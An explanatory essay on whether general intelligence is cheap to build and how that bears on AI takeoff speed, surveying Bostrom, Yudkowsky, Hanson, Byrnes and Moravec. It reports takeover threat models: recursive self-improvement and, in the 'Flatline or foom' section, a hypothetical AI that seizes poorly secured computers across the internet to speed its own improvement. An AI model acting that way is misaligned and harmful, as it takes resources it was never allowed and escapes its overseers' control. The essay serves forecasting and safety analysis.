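# Is intelligence cheap to create? What the difficulty of building minds implies about the speed of AI takeoff

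## What "cheap" means, and what a takeoff is

AI takeoff is the passage from artificial intelligence of roughly human ability to artificial intelligence far beyond it. Researchers disagree widely about how long it would last and how abruptly it would begin, and much of their disagreement stems from different views of how hard general intelligence is to produce. Those who think a mind is easy to build once someone has the right idea tend to expect a short, abrupt takeoff, while those who think a mind consists of many abilities that each take long work to get right tend to expect a gradual one that outsiders can watch. The link between difficulty and speed is looser than it looks, partly because "cheap" can mean several different things.

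General intelligence here means the ability to work out how to do new tasks across most domains, as humans do, without being redesigned for each one. An accountant who learns to sail shows this ability, which a chess program lacks. Forecasters often prefer an economic test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND survey drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. That definition suits questions about jobs, but a developer could in principle meet it by training a thousand skills separately, which would leave open whether a general method is cheap to create.

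The speed of takeoff matters to forecasters because it determines how much warning people get. Sarma and colleagues treat it as one of three questions that forecasts depend on, along with whether today's methods will be enough at larger scale and how quickly the economy would absorb the result. If progress is gradual, AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and each stage has visible effects before the next begins. If AI systems take over most of AI research and compress years of progress into months or weeks, the whole transition could happen inside a laboratory before officials notice it. Other forecasters expect bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory to put a decade or more between AI that can fully automate research and AI that substantially exceeds people at virtually everything. Whether a safety programme that takes five years to mature would be ready in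 time depends on which of these forecasts is right.

### Five costs

A claim that intelligence is cheap could concern any of the following:

- Discovery cost: the research effort it takes to find a design that works.
- Design size: how much information it takes to specify the design, before any learning.
- Training cost: the computation and data it takes to bring a system built on the design to a given ability.
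- Running cost: the computation it takes to operate the trained system.
- Improvement cost: the research effort it takes to make a working system better by a given factor.

A mathematical proof can be low in some of these costs and high in others. In 1640 Pierre de Fermat claimed that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For example, 13 is 4 + 9, and 29 is 4 + 25. Leonhard Euler found a proof about a century later, and in 1990 Don Zagier published one that fits in a single sentence. Mathematicians took 350 years to arrive at this tiny design, although nobody was looking full time and they built a great deal of theory in between. Checking the sentence is quick, so the running cost is low, but a reader first needs years of schooling to understand it, which is a training cost. Having the proof may also do little to shorten the search for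 the next theorem.

A compact design can be easy or very hard to discover. A design that fits in 1,000 bits, about one line of text, is one of 2^1000 possible strings, or roughly 10^301, which is far too many to try them all. Researchers do much better than blind search because they use theory and partial successes to decide where to look. How much better depends on whether near misses work a little or fail completely.

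Training a model is a separate expense from running it, and an expensive training run may speed up takeoff rather than slow it, because the computers used for training can run copies of the model as AI researchers as soon as training ends. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* explains that a developer who trains a model on ten times as much data, in the same number of weeks, needs a supercomputer ten times as large, which can then run ten times as many copies of the finished model. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, estimate that a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce by 100,000. That number is a guess about a system that does not yet exist, but the mechanism does not depend on it.

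### Three properties of a takeoff

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, summarises it in *Superintelligence 6* (2014): takeoff is the stretch between human-level machine intelligence and a machine that is radically superintelligent, and it is slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. (A takeoff of three weeks falls between two of his bands.)

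Other writers use different endpoints. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's takeoff ends at about the point where Bostrom's starts, so two forecasters who both predict a three-year takeoff may be describing consecutive periods. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures takeoff by economic growth instead. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any historical precedent.

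Much of the confusion comes from "fast" and "slow", which people apply to at least three different properties. The first is speed in calendar time. The second is discontinuity, a jump in ability well above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a score has risen by 10 points a year and a new system raises it by 50 points overnight, the jump is worth five years. The result depends on a judgment about which trend to use, since a straight line and an exponential curve through the same data give different predictions. The third property is concentration, or how far one project pulls ahead of everyone else. The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, draws similar distinctions and also separates all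 of them from what forecasters call timelines, meaning how long it will take for advanced AI to arrive.

A takeoff can be fast without a sudden jump in ability. A commenter on the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* gives a hypothetical in which larger training runs alone lead to superintelligence. The first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation) to train, and superintelligence takes 10^34. Ability rises smoothly with computation, but superintelligence takes only about 3.3 times as much computation as the first transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training computation for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the gap closes in under a year.

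The post goes further and argues, with modest confidence, that a smooth takeoff should on average be quicker than a sharp one, because AI helps to develop AI throughout a smooth takeoff, while developers in a sharp one get little such help until near the end. The argument seems right, but it compares whole histories of AI development and leaves open how long the last stretch above human level would take.

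Concentration can also vary independently. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a personal wiki, credits the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo with scenarios in which one project gains a decisive advantage even though no project makes a sudden leap. In these scenarios, a small lead is enough if it grows. The economist Robin Hanson has held nearly the opposite view, that growth will be very rapid but spread across many projects.

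### Effort and recalcitrance

Bostrom ties the difficulty of intelligence to the speed of takeoff with one relation:

rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance

Effort, for which his own term is "optimization power", is all the work that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists, or how much effort one unit of improvement takes. It is close to improvement cost, except that Bostrom also counts gains from buying more hardware or giving the system more to read. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that intelligence came in points:

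- 100 units of effort a year / 20 units per point = 5 points a year
- 200 units of effort a year / 40 units per point = 5 points a year

Effort doubles from one line to the next, but the rate stays the same because each point takes twice as much work. If recalcitrance had instead fallen to 10, the same 200 units of effort would have produced 20 points a year.

As Grace notes, the relation is true by definition. It can't be used to forecast anything without a view of how effort and recalcitrance change over time, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence in which to check the result. Bostrom thinks that recalcitrance is high for whole organisations, since a vast amount of work makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year, but that it could be very low for AI if a last key insight arrives when everything else is ready. The new system could then use existing hardware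 and humanity's accumulated writing. Effort would rise as success attracts money, and would rise faster still after "crossover", the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. From then on the process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors better. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely.

Grace doubts this. The step she finds most open to dispute is the claim that human-level AI would either grow explosively before crossover or already be close to it. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches. The improvement saves 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is negligible until the product does a large share of its makers' work. Another objection, raised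 in the discussion under her notes, is that if hardware and text are cheap and helpful, developers will have exploited them on the way to human level, leaving little for a system that reaches it. This objection has force if AI approaches human level gradually, but much less if the design does not work at all until someone finds the missing piece.

### Rival views of the difficulty

In a long exchange with Hanson that began in 2008 and later became a book, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that intelligence is cheap to create. On this view, intelligence has a simple core, one compact learning method that accounts for most of general intelligence. Steven Byrnes's scenario, in which researchers find a brain-like method of this kind, is a recent version. Hanson's side holds that intelligence consists of many parts, most of them hard to acquire,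 and that no single idea can replace the rest. Many people who work on large language models, the neural networks behind today's leading AI systems, hold that the method is simple but needs enormous computation, so the design is small and the training cost is huge. Some expect each improvement to take more research than the one before, however hard the original design was. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the question behind this last view in numerical terms, as whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one.

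These positions are more compatible than the debate suggests. Someone can believe that intelligence has a simple core, think that core is hard to find, and expect improvement to get steeply harder above human level. In practice, the camps differ in how they make two inferences.

Evolution produced human minds, the genome that specifies a brain is finite, and language models have improved as developers used more computation on them. Each of these facts is evidence about some of the five costs of creating intelligence, but weak evidence about the others. A small genome, for example, doesn't show that the discovery will be easy, because something short can still be hard to find, as Zagier's one-sentence proof was.

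The other inference is from the difficulty of creating intelligence to the speed of takeoff. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a common form of it, in which general intelligence is like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. Low cost doesn't guarantee such a jump, because many weaker versions of a cheap design might work fairly well and arrive earlier. High cost doesn't rule one out either. If the missing piece is small and very hard to find, and nothing works without it, decades of slow research could end in a jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* distinguishes a jump in ability without any self-improvement from an intelligence explosion, in which AI's own research feeds back into its abilities. The jump depends mostly on how the design is put together and on what people have before they find it. The explosion depends on improvement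 cost, and a design could be cheap to discover and train but still very expensive to improve.

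## The case that intelligence is cheap

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a small group of programmers to set off both a sudden jump in AI ability and an intelligence explosion, or "foom" in slang. His exchange with Hanson is collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). According to Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, most AI safety researchers now regard Yudkowsky's picture as very unlikely or already refuted. Byrnes (2025) still defends something close to it in *Foom & Doom 1*, but he thinks takeoff would be abrupt even if AI did nothing to improve itself.

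### Yudkowsky's few deep insights

Yudkowsky thinks a mind's power comes mostly from its architecture, meaning the way it is organised to learn, and that good architecture comes mostly from deep insights. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, such as Newton's calculus. He contrasts this with a fable about creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, then a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on until they have so many special cases that a general ability to add would bring them no advantage. Someone who understands addition doesn't need the special cases. If intelligence is like addition in this way, programmers who grasp the general rule could suddenly pull far ahead of those who don't.

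In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights, each roughly as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He ruled out one and a thousand, and thought a hundred unlikely. He based the estimate on comparing what cognitive scientists seemed to understand with what they didn't, and he conceded that it was intuitive. Ten such insights would still take a lot of research, but he expected a team to get some of its ideas from published work. He borrowed the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" for a scenario in which a team much like the AI projects of the day adds some new insights of its own and builds an AI that can reprogram itself.

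He also expected a mind to take few resources to train and run. He wrote that a well-designed mind should do more than a human while using less sensory data and fewer computing operations, so a few programmers could teach it at first and it could learn the rest from text on the internet. In a comment, he said he suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. He reasoned that evolution is a poor designer and that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. He called the estimate a very rough guess with no real numbers behind it.

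Hanson asked why the flaws of human minds should imply that better ones are easy to build. Yudkowsky answered that scientists spend little of their thinking on key insights and much of it on false leads and pet ideas, and that correcting such flaws could speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he can tell when a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. This is a good reply, because visible flaws are evidence that better designs exist but reveal little about how much research it takes to find one.

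### Flatline or foom

Yudkowsky gets from an AI that can reprogram itself to an explosion by way of feedback. He compares it to a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount each year, so total earnings grow in a straight line:

y = mt

An investor who puts the interest into more bonds earns interest on that too, so the rate of growth depends on what has already accumulated:

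dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt), from a starting value of 1

Human researchers already improve their tools and knowledge in this way, but they can't rewrite their own brains. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would use the new methods to make its next improvements. Yudkowsky expects that its intelligence would either grow much faster than an ordinary exponential or barely grow at all.

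Yudkowsky's examples of self-improvement that gains close to nothing are real programs. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, can optimise its own code once and run perhaps 50 percent faster, but a second pass gains nothing. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, revised its own rules of thumb, used the better rules to make a few more revisions, and then stalled. Yudkowsky thinks an AI would improve at a steady pace that people find comfortable only if its returns diminished to exactly the right degree, which would be an odd coincidence. Hanson answered that economies are full of loops in which one thing speeds up another, and that these usually still add up to steady exponential growth.

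The first nuclear reactor shows how a smooth process could still take people by surprise. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of uranium and graphite until each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other atom to split. The reaction would have died away at an average of 0.9994, but at 1.0006, which the team reached with the 57th layer, it doubled every two minutes. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* Yudkowsky asks what the corresponding number would be for an AI, meaning how many further improvements each improvement leads to. He admits the analogy is inexact, because a reactor repeats one reaction while an AI has to invent something new each time. Fermi could also calculate in advance which layer would make the reaction sustain itself, and nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI.

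Yudkowsky's argument requires less speed than his critics often suppose. Hanson summarised the view as growth of twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that people might spend some years pushing the AI up to the critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and by more after that. He added that his argument would hold just as well if the explosion took two years. A processor running at 2 billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^17 in two years, and he saw no reason for the process to follow human timescales.

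Self-improvement was the largest factor in this forecast, but others included a sudden gain in computing power. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors. It calculates that the improvements it has planned will take fifty years, so it takes over poorly secured computers across the internet. He supposes that ten thousand times as much computing power might make the AI only ten times as fast. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system.

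### How simple is the "simple core"?

The label "simple core" fits Yudkowsky badly. Six years before the debate, his *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He described a mind as a system of specialised parts that depend on one another. He thought a mind missing an essential part would fail, as a person without a heart would, rather than work slightly less efficiently. He blamed many of AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain intelligence as a single equation can explain many physical phenomena. He warned that even a primitive general AI might need a great deal of machinery.

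By 2011 he was talking about ten insights, which sounds easier, but he still rejected the idea that there was only one. This is compatible with his earlier position if a handful of principles can guide the design of many parts. In the 2002 paper, he argues that human engineers can assemble a crude but complete mind early because, unlike evolution, they can plan several components together. That mind could then help build the rest.

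A "simple core" in the sense of one compact learning method is closer to Byrnes's view than to Yudkowsky's, because Byrnes thinks there is much less to build. Yudkowsky thinks a mind is complicated, so he needs self-improvement to explain how a small team could end up with one. If self-improvement turned out to be slow, his team would be left with a feeble mind and many parts still to make.

### A learning method that nobody has found

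Byrnes defines intelligence as the ability to figure out things one doesn't know, rather than a large stock of knowledge. His test is whether AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people can do this without another species assigning tasks and keeping the project on course, but in 2025 he judged that AI was nowhere near doing it without people. He also points out that the world's 8 billion people share roughly one brain design. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain, and one AI design could likewise learn new tasks without being redesigned. Many researchers expect AI systems to take over the work of adapting AI to each new industry, whereas he expects that work to be unnecessary.

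The design he has in mind is a learning method like that of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He argues that such a method exists because the brain uses one, and that it is fairly compact because the brain's plan has to fit in the genome. Neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars studying the cortex and have dozens of theories of how it works, but they don't agree on one. He therefore thinks the method is hard to discover, and he offers an estimate of "probably 5 to 25 years" with little confidence. He answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method by saying that simple ideas sometimes take a long time to find.

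He expects almost everything after the discovery to be cheap. He thinks one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He puts the training computation at a thousandth of what developers were using for large language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, which was probably trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth is about 2 × 10^22. In practice, he expects researchers to use at least ten or so of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and to finish a training run in perhaps a couple of weeks.

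These numbers roughly agree. Ten H100s at a nominal 10^15 FLOP/s each would perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP in about 23 days. The single card fits less well. At around 10^14 FLOP/s it would need about six years, but Byrnes supposes it would take many months, which implies a requirement about a tenth as large. The estimates rest on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he defends those opinions in an earlier essay.

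His most unusual estimate is that once the new method is clearly relevant to general intelligence, 0 to 30 person-years of further research would produce superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027*, a forecast built around language models, estimates millions of person-years for the same step.

Byrnes's estimate of thirty person-years depends heavily on where he starts counting. He starts when a method is "clearly relevant", meaning that many people believe it will soon lead to general intelligence, or use it widely for intellectual work, or can see it doing impressive things in such work. Language models met this standard some time ago. They have also made it harder for other methods to meet, since a new method will attract little money or attention until it can do something that language models can't. The estimate leaves out any earlier research, which could be long and expensive. A sceptic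 could accept the estimate and still think that the method will take a century to become clearly relevant.

### Learning from scratch

Byrnes thinks that reaching relevance is most of the work because of a difference in how machines can learn. A language model gets nearly all its power from imitating what people tend to write in a given context. This makes it capable quickly, but its abilities naturally level off around what people already know, and it is unclear how to go much further.

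A brain-like AI would have no such shortcut. In Byrnes's example, when Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she usually says "huh?" rather than repeating it the next time the subject comes up. Children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language will create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model whose training data contained no grammatical language would not produce one. A system that learns as people do has to build its own understanding from scratch. Byrnes argues that anything that could stop such a system from reaching superintelligence would already have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. A method that can reach human level should then be able to pass it with more training and a few small changes.

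His model for this is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more. In comments on a later post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), he notes that AlphaZero overtook centuries of human knowledge of these games in 72-hour training runs.

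Byrnes responds to the objection that developers now train language models by trial and error too, using reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. He thinks this only slightly changes what the model has learned from text, even when it has a large effect on performance. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice is never. If RL raises the figure to 95 percent a step, the model succeeds in more than a third of its attempts. This looks like a new ability, but the model could already take each step. AlphaZero, by contrast, had to build all its knowledge of the game through practice.

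As a commenter on that post objected, Go is a very favourable case. The rules are exact, a computer can quickly play millions of games against itself, and every game has a clear result. Someone learning to run a company has none of these advantages. AlphaZero shows that a program need not stop improving at human level when practice is fast, but it is much weaker evidence about fields in which practice is slow and success is hard to judge.

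Another critic, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, used the same game to argue for a slower takeoff. Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and some that relied on human games and rules of thumb came fairly close to the best players before AlphaZero existed. The critic estimated that a program of AlphaZero's type needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to get from a skilled human's level to one far above the best human's. The two sides disagree about how much computation training will take, which determines whether this gap matters. A factor of 300 hardly matters if training takes a single graphics card, because a small company could buy 300 cards, but it matters a great deal if the first version that works already fills a large data centre. The critic expects the second case, in which an inefficient early version automates much of AI research more than a year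 before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

The same critic thought that developers would mix the new method with imitation to get useful results sooner, which would make the takeoff more gradual. Byrnes doubted that the mixture would help. He argued that a reflex to repeat whatever Bob said would make Alice understand less, and that this is different from learning to predict what Bob would say, which is useful. He added that his claim covers only the period after the new method does something impressive that language models can't do, so a mixture that only matched them would not count against it. The critic replied that people do learn by imitation, whatever one calls it, and that an AI with far more data could make better use of it than they do. Neither had experimental evidence, since the new method doesn't exist yet.

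### Takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes estimates that AI will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in 0 to 2 years. At the low end, one training run would pass both thresholds, perhaps in the same week. He thinks a group with a large lead and excellent secrecy could choose to go slowly, but he expects this to add months at best.

Byrnes disagrees with other people who expect a fast takeoff about what Bostrom calls effort and recalcitrance. Those who expect language models to cause one mostly assume that recalcitrance is high and rising steeply, and that effort will rise even faster as AI systems join the research. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone finds the right method, so ordinary effort by a few people would be enough. Much of the remaining improvement would need no new theory. Developers could give the system more neurons than a brain has, run it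 faster, make copies of it, and merge what the copies learn. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look it up in some 100,000 papers about how the brain works.

AI systems might well improve themselves, but he thinks this would only shorten a period that was already short. An AI could do excellent AI research only if it had a general ability to figure things out, which would also make it good at everything else. By then, the part of the takeoff that people argue about would be over. Yudkowsky instead thinks self-improvement would come earlier and bring a fairly weak AI up to that level.

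Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a gradual takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let the method do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. A second critic suggested that the brain might rely on about twenty separate innovations, each hard to find and each making an AI somewhat smarter. A few of them might be enough for a dull or very expensive general intelligence, and the rest could take years to find. Byrnes replied that a system lacking any essential part would not impress anyone. That is possible, but it assumes that the parts are nearly useless until they are all combined, which needn't be true of a compact design. The same question applies to Yudkowsky's ten insights, since a mind built on seven of them might be useful while the other three were still a long way off.

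The two versions of the cheap view compare as follows:

| Cost | Yudkowsky, 2008–2011 | Byrnes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery cost | About ten insights, within reach of a small team that also uses published work | High, with perhaps 5 to 25 years still to go |
| Design size | A modest number of principles, but many parts | Small enough to fit in the genome |
| Training cost | Low, with a few human teachers and then text from the internet | Low, about one gaming graphics card |
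| Running cost | Low, about one desktop computer | Low, about one gaming graphics card |
| Improvement cost | Low once the AI can improve itself | Low, 0 to 30 person-years from clear relevance to superintelligence |

### Who could build it

If Byrnes is right about training cost, tens of thousands of actors around the world will probably be able to train a superintelligence from scratch once the method is known and developed. Governments would gain only a little from watching the largest data centres. The research that matters would be done by people experimenting with small models and publishing the results, and he thinks regulators have almost no chance of controlling that. Takeoff could still be local, because if the method goes from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less, the first group to get it working might reach superintelligence before most of the others had noticed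 the method.

All of this assumes that language models don't reach superintelligence first. Byrnes believes they never will, whatever further training or software developers add. He says that he won't argue for this belief in the essay, that he could be wrong, and that other people should plan for that possibility. If he is wrong, a cheap brain-like method might still exist, but it would arrive in a world already changed by other superintelligent systems, and his forecast of a sudden takeoff in an unprepared world would fail. He also considers whether language models might discover the new method themselves. He expects them to help with the research as other software tools do, and he thinks the dangerous period would begin after the discovery in any case.

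He still held this premise in 2026, after language models had begun to produce new results in mathematics. In the discussion of his post on imitative learning, he argued that mathematicians could absorb such results quickly because they fit existing concepts. He repeated his opinion, again without defending it, that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't and never will. He admitted he finds it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions about what future models won't be able to do.

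## The case that intelligence is costly, in knowledge or in computing power

Two groups expect AI to improve gradually, and they disagree with each other about as much as with Yudkowsky and Byrnes. Hanson doubts that a compact method could account for most of general intelligence, because he thinks ability comes mainly from a huge stock of knowledge and tools. Others accept that the method may be simple but expect it to need so much computation that people will build and use many weaker versions first.

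### Thousands of small insights

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool. Toolmakers use tools, so a better lathe can help make a better drill, which helps make a better lathe. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another unusually fast, and it plans to keep them to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

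The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the importance of computers long before most people and ran a skilled team for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. In one of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson doubts that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

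Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project lacked recursion, meaning its output didn't feed back into its own work quickly enough. This is a reasonable objection to the analogy, but it shows only that an AI might find the thousands of small insights faster, not that it could do without them.

By 2011 Hanson had narrowed the dispute to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights about thinking are. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), he rejects a scenario in which a team builds an AI around one powerful new insight into the architecture of minds. The AI then finds further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, even though those teams share their results. It rebuilds itself around each new insight, and within a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world. Hanson doesn't count fast chips or editable code as part of this advantage, because every competing team has them.

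To win, an AI has to outdo the whole field, not just the best human researcher. A commenter on the post objected that the first mover could win even if insights don't come in large chunks. If the best researcher has H insights a week, the first AI to surpass that person might have 10H or even 100H. But 5,000 researchers who each produce a tenth as much as the best one would together have 500H. The objection is stronger if the AI's owner can run thousands of copies, since six copies at 100H would overtake this hypothetical field.

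### Growth without new brains

Yudkowsky had offered six reasons to think that powerful insights into the architecture of minds remain undiscovered, and Hanson tried to explain each another way. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which might suggest that clever people's minds have some special design feature. Hanson replied that the same pattern could come from a general resource in brain chemistry, from tasks that help one another, or from talented people marrying each other. Human reasoning has many flaws, but he argued that any mind has to give up some accuracy for speed and economy, and that cheaper computing will reduce the errors without a new design. He also said that researchers who concentrate on architecture are a small minority of the field, and that universities discourage the large projects needed to integrate a lot of knowledge because small changes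 to them are hard to publish.

The rest of Yudkowsky's evidence is historical. Humans completely dominate chimpanzees, our close relatives, and no chimpanzee can work as a scientist. Hanson attributes our dominance to culture, which lets people accumulate what others have learned. Chimpanzees have some culture, but humans had language to pass on ideas precisely, and free hands and wide ranges that made those ideas more useful. Hanson thinks culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, then much larger ones. He adds that many people couldn't work as scientists either, and nobody thinks they lack part of the human design. Science appeared without any change in brains, once enough people were communicating with one another to sustain it.

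He finds that whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, but didn't immediately make it larger. The farming and industrial revolutions also raised a growth rate rather than producing an immediate gain. He concludes that all three changes depended on better ways to spread innovations, and that any improvement in brain design must have worked mainly by helping innovations spread.

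This history is better evidence against one team taking over than against rapid growth. If culture has a threshold, a modest change that crosses it can have enormous effects without any deep insight. Computers can also copy what they learn, which lets them share it far more exactly than people can. Hanson could accept a very fast takeoff of this kind, as long as many teams took part.

Whether they would take part depends on conditions Hanson listed in 2008. Competitors end up further apart when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and stay closer together when information leaks and when they share standards. If firms need one another's products, a winner's suppliers gain along with the winner. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but latecomers to farming and industry did much better, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more. Yudkowsky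 accepted the whole list and added recursion. If AI laboratories kept their work secret, one of them could pull far ahead by small steps, even if Hanson were right that no large insights remain.

### The evidence for content

Hanson's general case against large insights starts from research on innovation, which finds that most value comes from many small improvements. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer and usually need many supporting ones, and intelligence has about the widest scope there is. This is a sensible starting point for a forecast, but it can't rule out an exception, because a few very large innovations could occur even if most value comes from small ones.

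Hanson also cites older AI researchers, who say that new architectures nearly always rearrange old ones. That is weaker evidence, since a rearrangement may work where the original failed. He also draws on Lenat's experience with Eurisko. Lenat concluded that the program had stalled for lack of knowledge, because the more one knows, the faster one can learn. He went on to build Cyc, a large store of everyday knowledge. Hanson admitted that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might need more knowledge, different knowledge, or a better format. Since any of these could be used to explain Cyc's failure, that failure could hardly count against the theory.

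His remaining reason suggests that intelligence takes a lot of computing power. He wrote that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture deserves only a little of the credit. He also credited the ability to combine many small contributions, as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson did. But the importance of cheap hardware could equally support the view that one simple method will work on a big enough computer.

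Hanson's position also leaves open where the knowledge comes from. If programmers have to write it in, as they did for Cyc, the design is enormous and takes many people many years. If the system can learn it, the design might be tiny, and the work would go into training instead. Intelligence would consist mostly of content in both cases, but the second is much closer to Byrnes's view.

### Waiting for faster computers

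The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case that intelligence requires a lot of computing power in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) and developed it in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978). While working on computer vision at Stanford, he compared a standard research computer with the human visual system and estimated that the machines were 100,000 to a million times too slow for the things people do most naturally. He thought this shortage was distorting the whole field, because researchers knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems but couldn't run them, so they spent their time looking for shortcuts that might not exist.

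Moravec compared this to building aircraft with weak engines. Flight is very difficult without enough power for the weight, but "with enough power anything will fly". Engineers could refine the aerodynamics once they had experience with bad aeroplanes. He likewise expected the first working AI systems to be inefficient and to help improve themselves.

He also argued that complicated designs needn't be impossibly hard to find. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. A designer with 20 yes-or-no choices faces 2^20 combinations, about a million. If the designer can settle the choices in four groups of five, there are only 4 × 2^5 = 128 combinations, plus some work to plan the whole. The result will probably be less efficient than the best of the million, but the designer will finish much sooner. The saving depends on being able to tell whether each group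 works before the others exist, which is what people dispute when they argue about whether part of a mind would be useful.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, rejected Moravec's conclusion almost at once. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he wrote that the ideas of the time might fall short of human intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought existing computers could reach human level with good enough programs. On McCarthy's view, the hard part is discovering how to program intelligence, and running it takes little computing power, so he was closer to Byrnes than to Moravec.

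Moravec's optimism about dates didn't hold up. In the 1978 version he thought that the gap in power could close within ten years and that machines might match people by the next decade. Two decades later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) blamed the delay on the computers that AI researchers had used. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs ran at about one MIPS (a million instructions per second) throughout. The field had started with some of the world's largest machines, then moved to cheaper ones as funding fell and the number of research groups grew. In reply to commentators on the paper, Moravec (1998) gave lack of money as a major reason and, as a minor one, the belief of McCarthy and others that AI didn't need more power.

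Slow computers could explain thirty years of slow progress in AI, but so could a lack of good ideas, which would also have discouraged funders. Chess helps separate the two explanations, because computer companies kept lending their best machines to chess programmers. Over forty years, chess programs rose from a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, to over 2700, the level of a world champion. Moravec attributed the rise to a handful of good ideas, a growing store of openings and endings, better scoring of positions, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. But chess, like Go, is an unusually favourable case.

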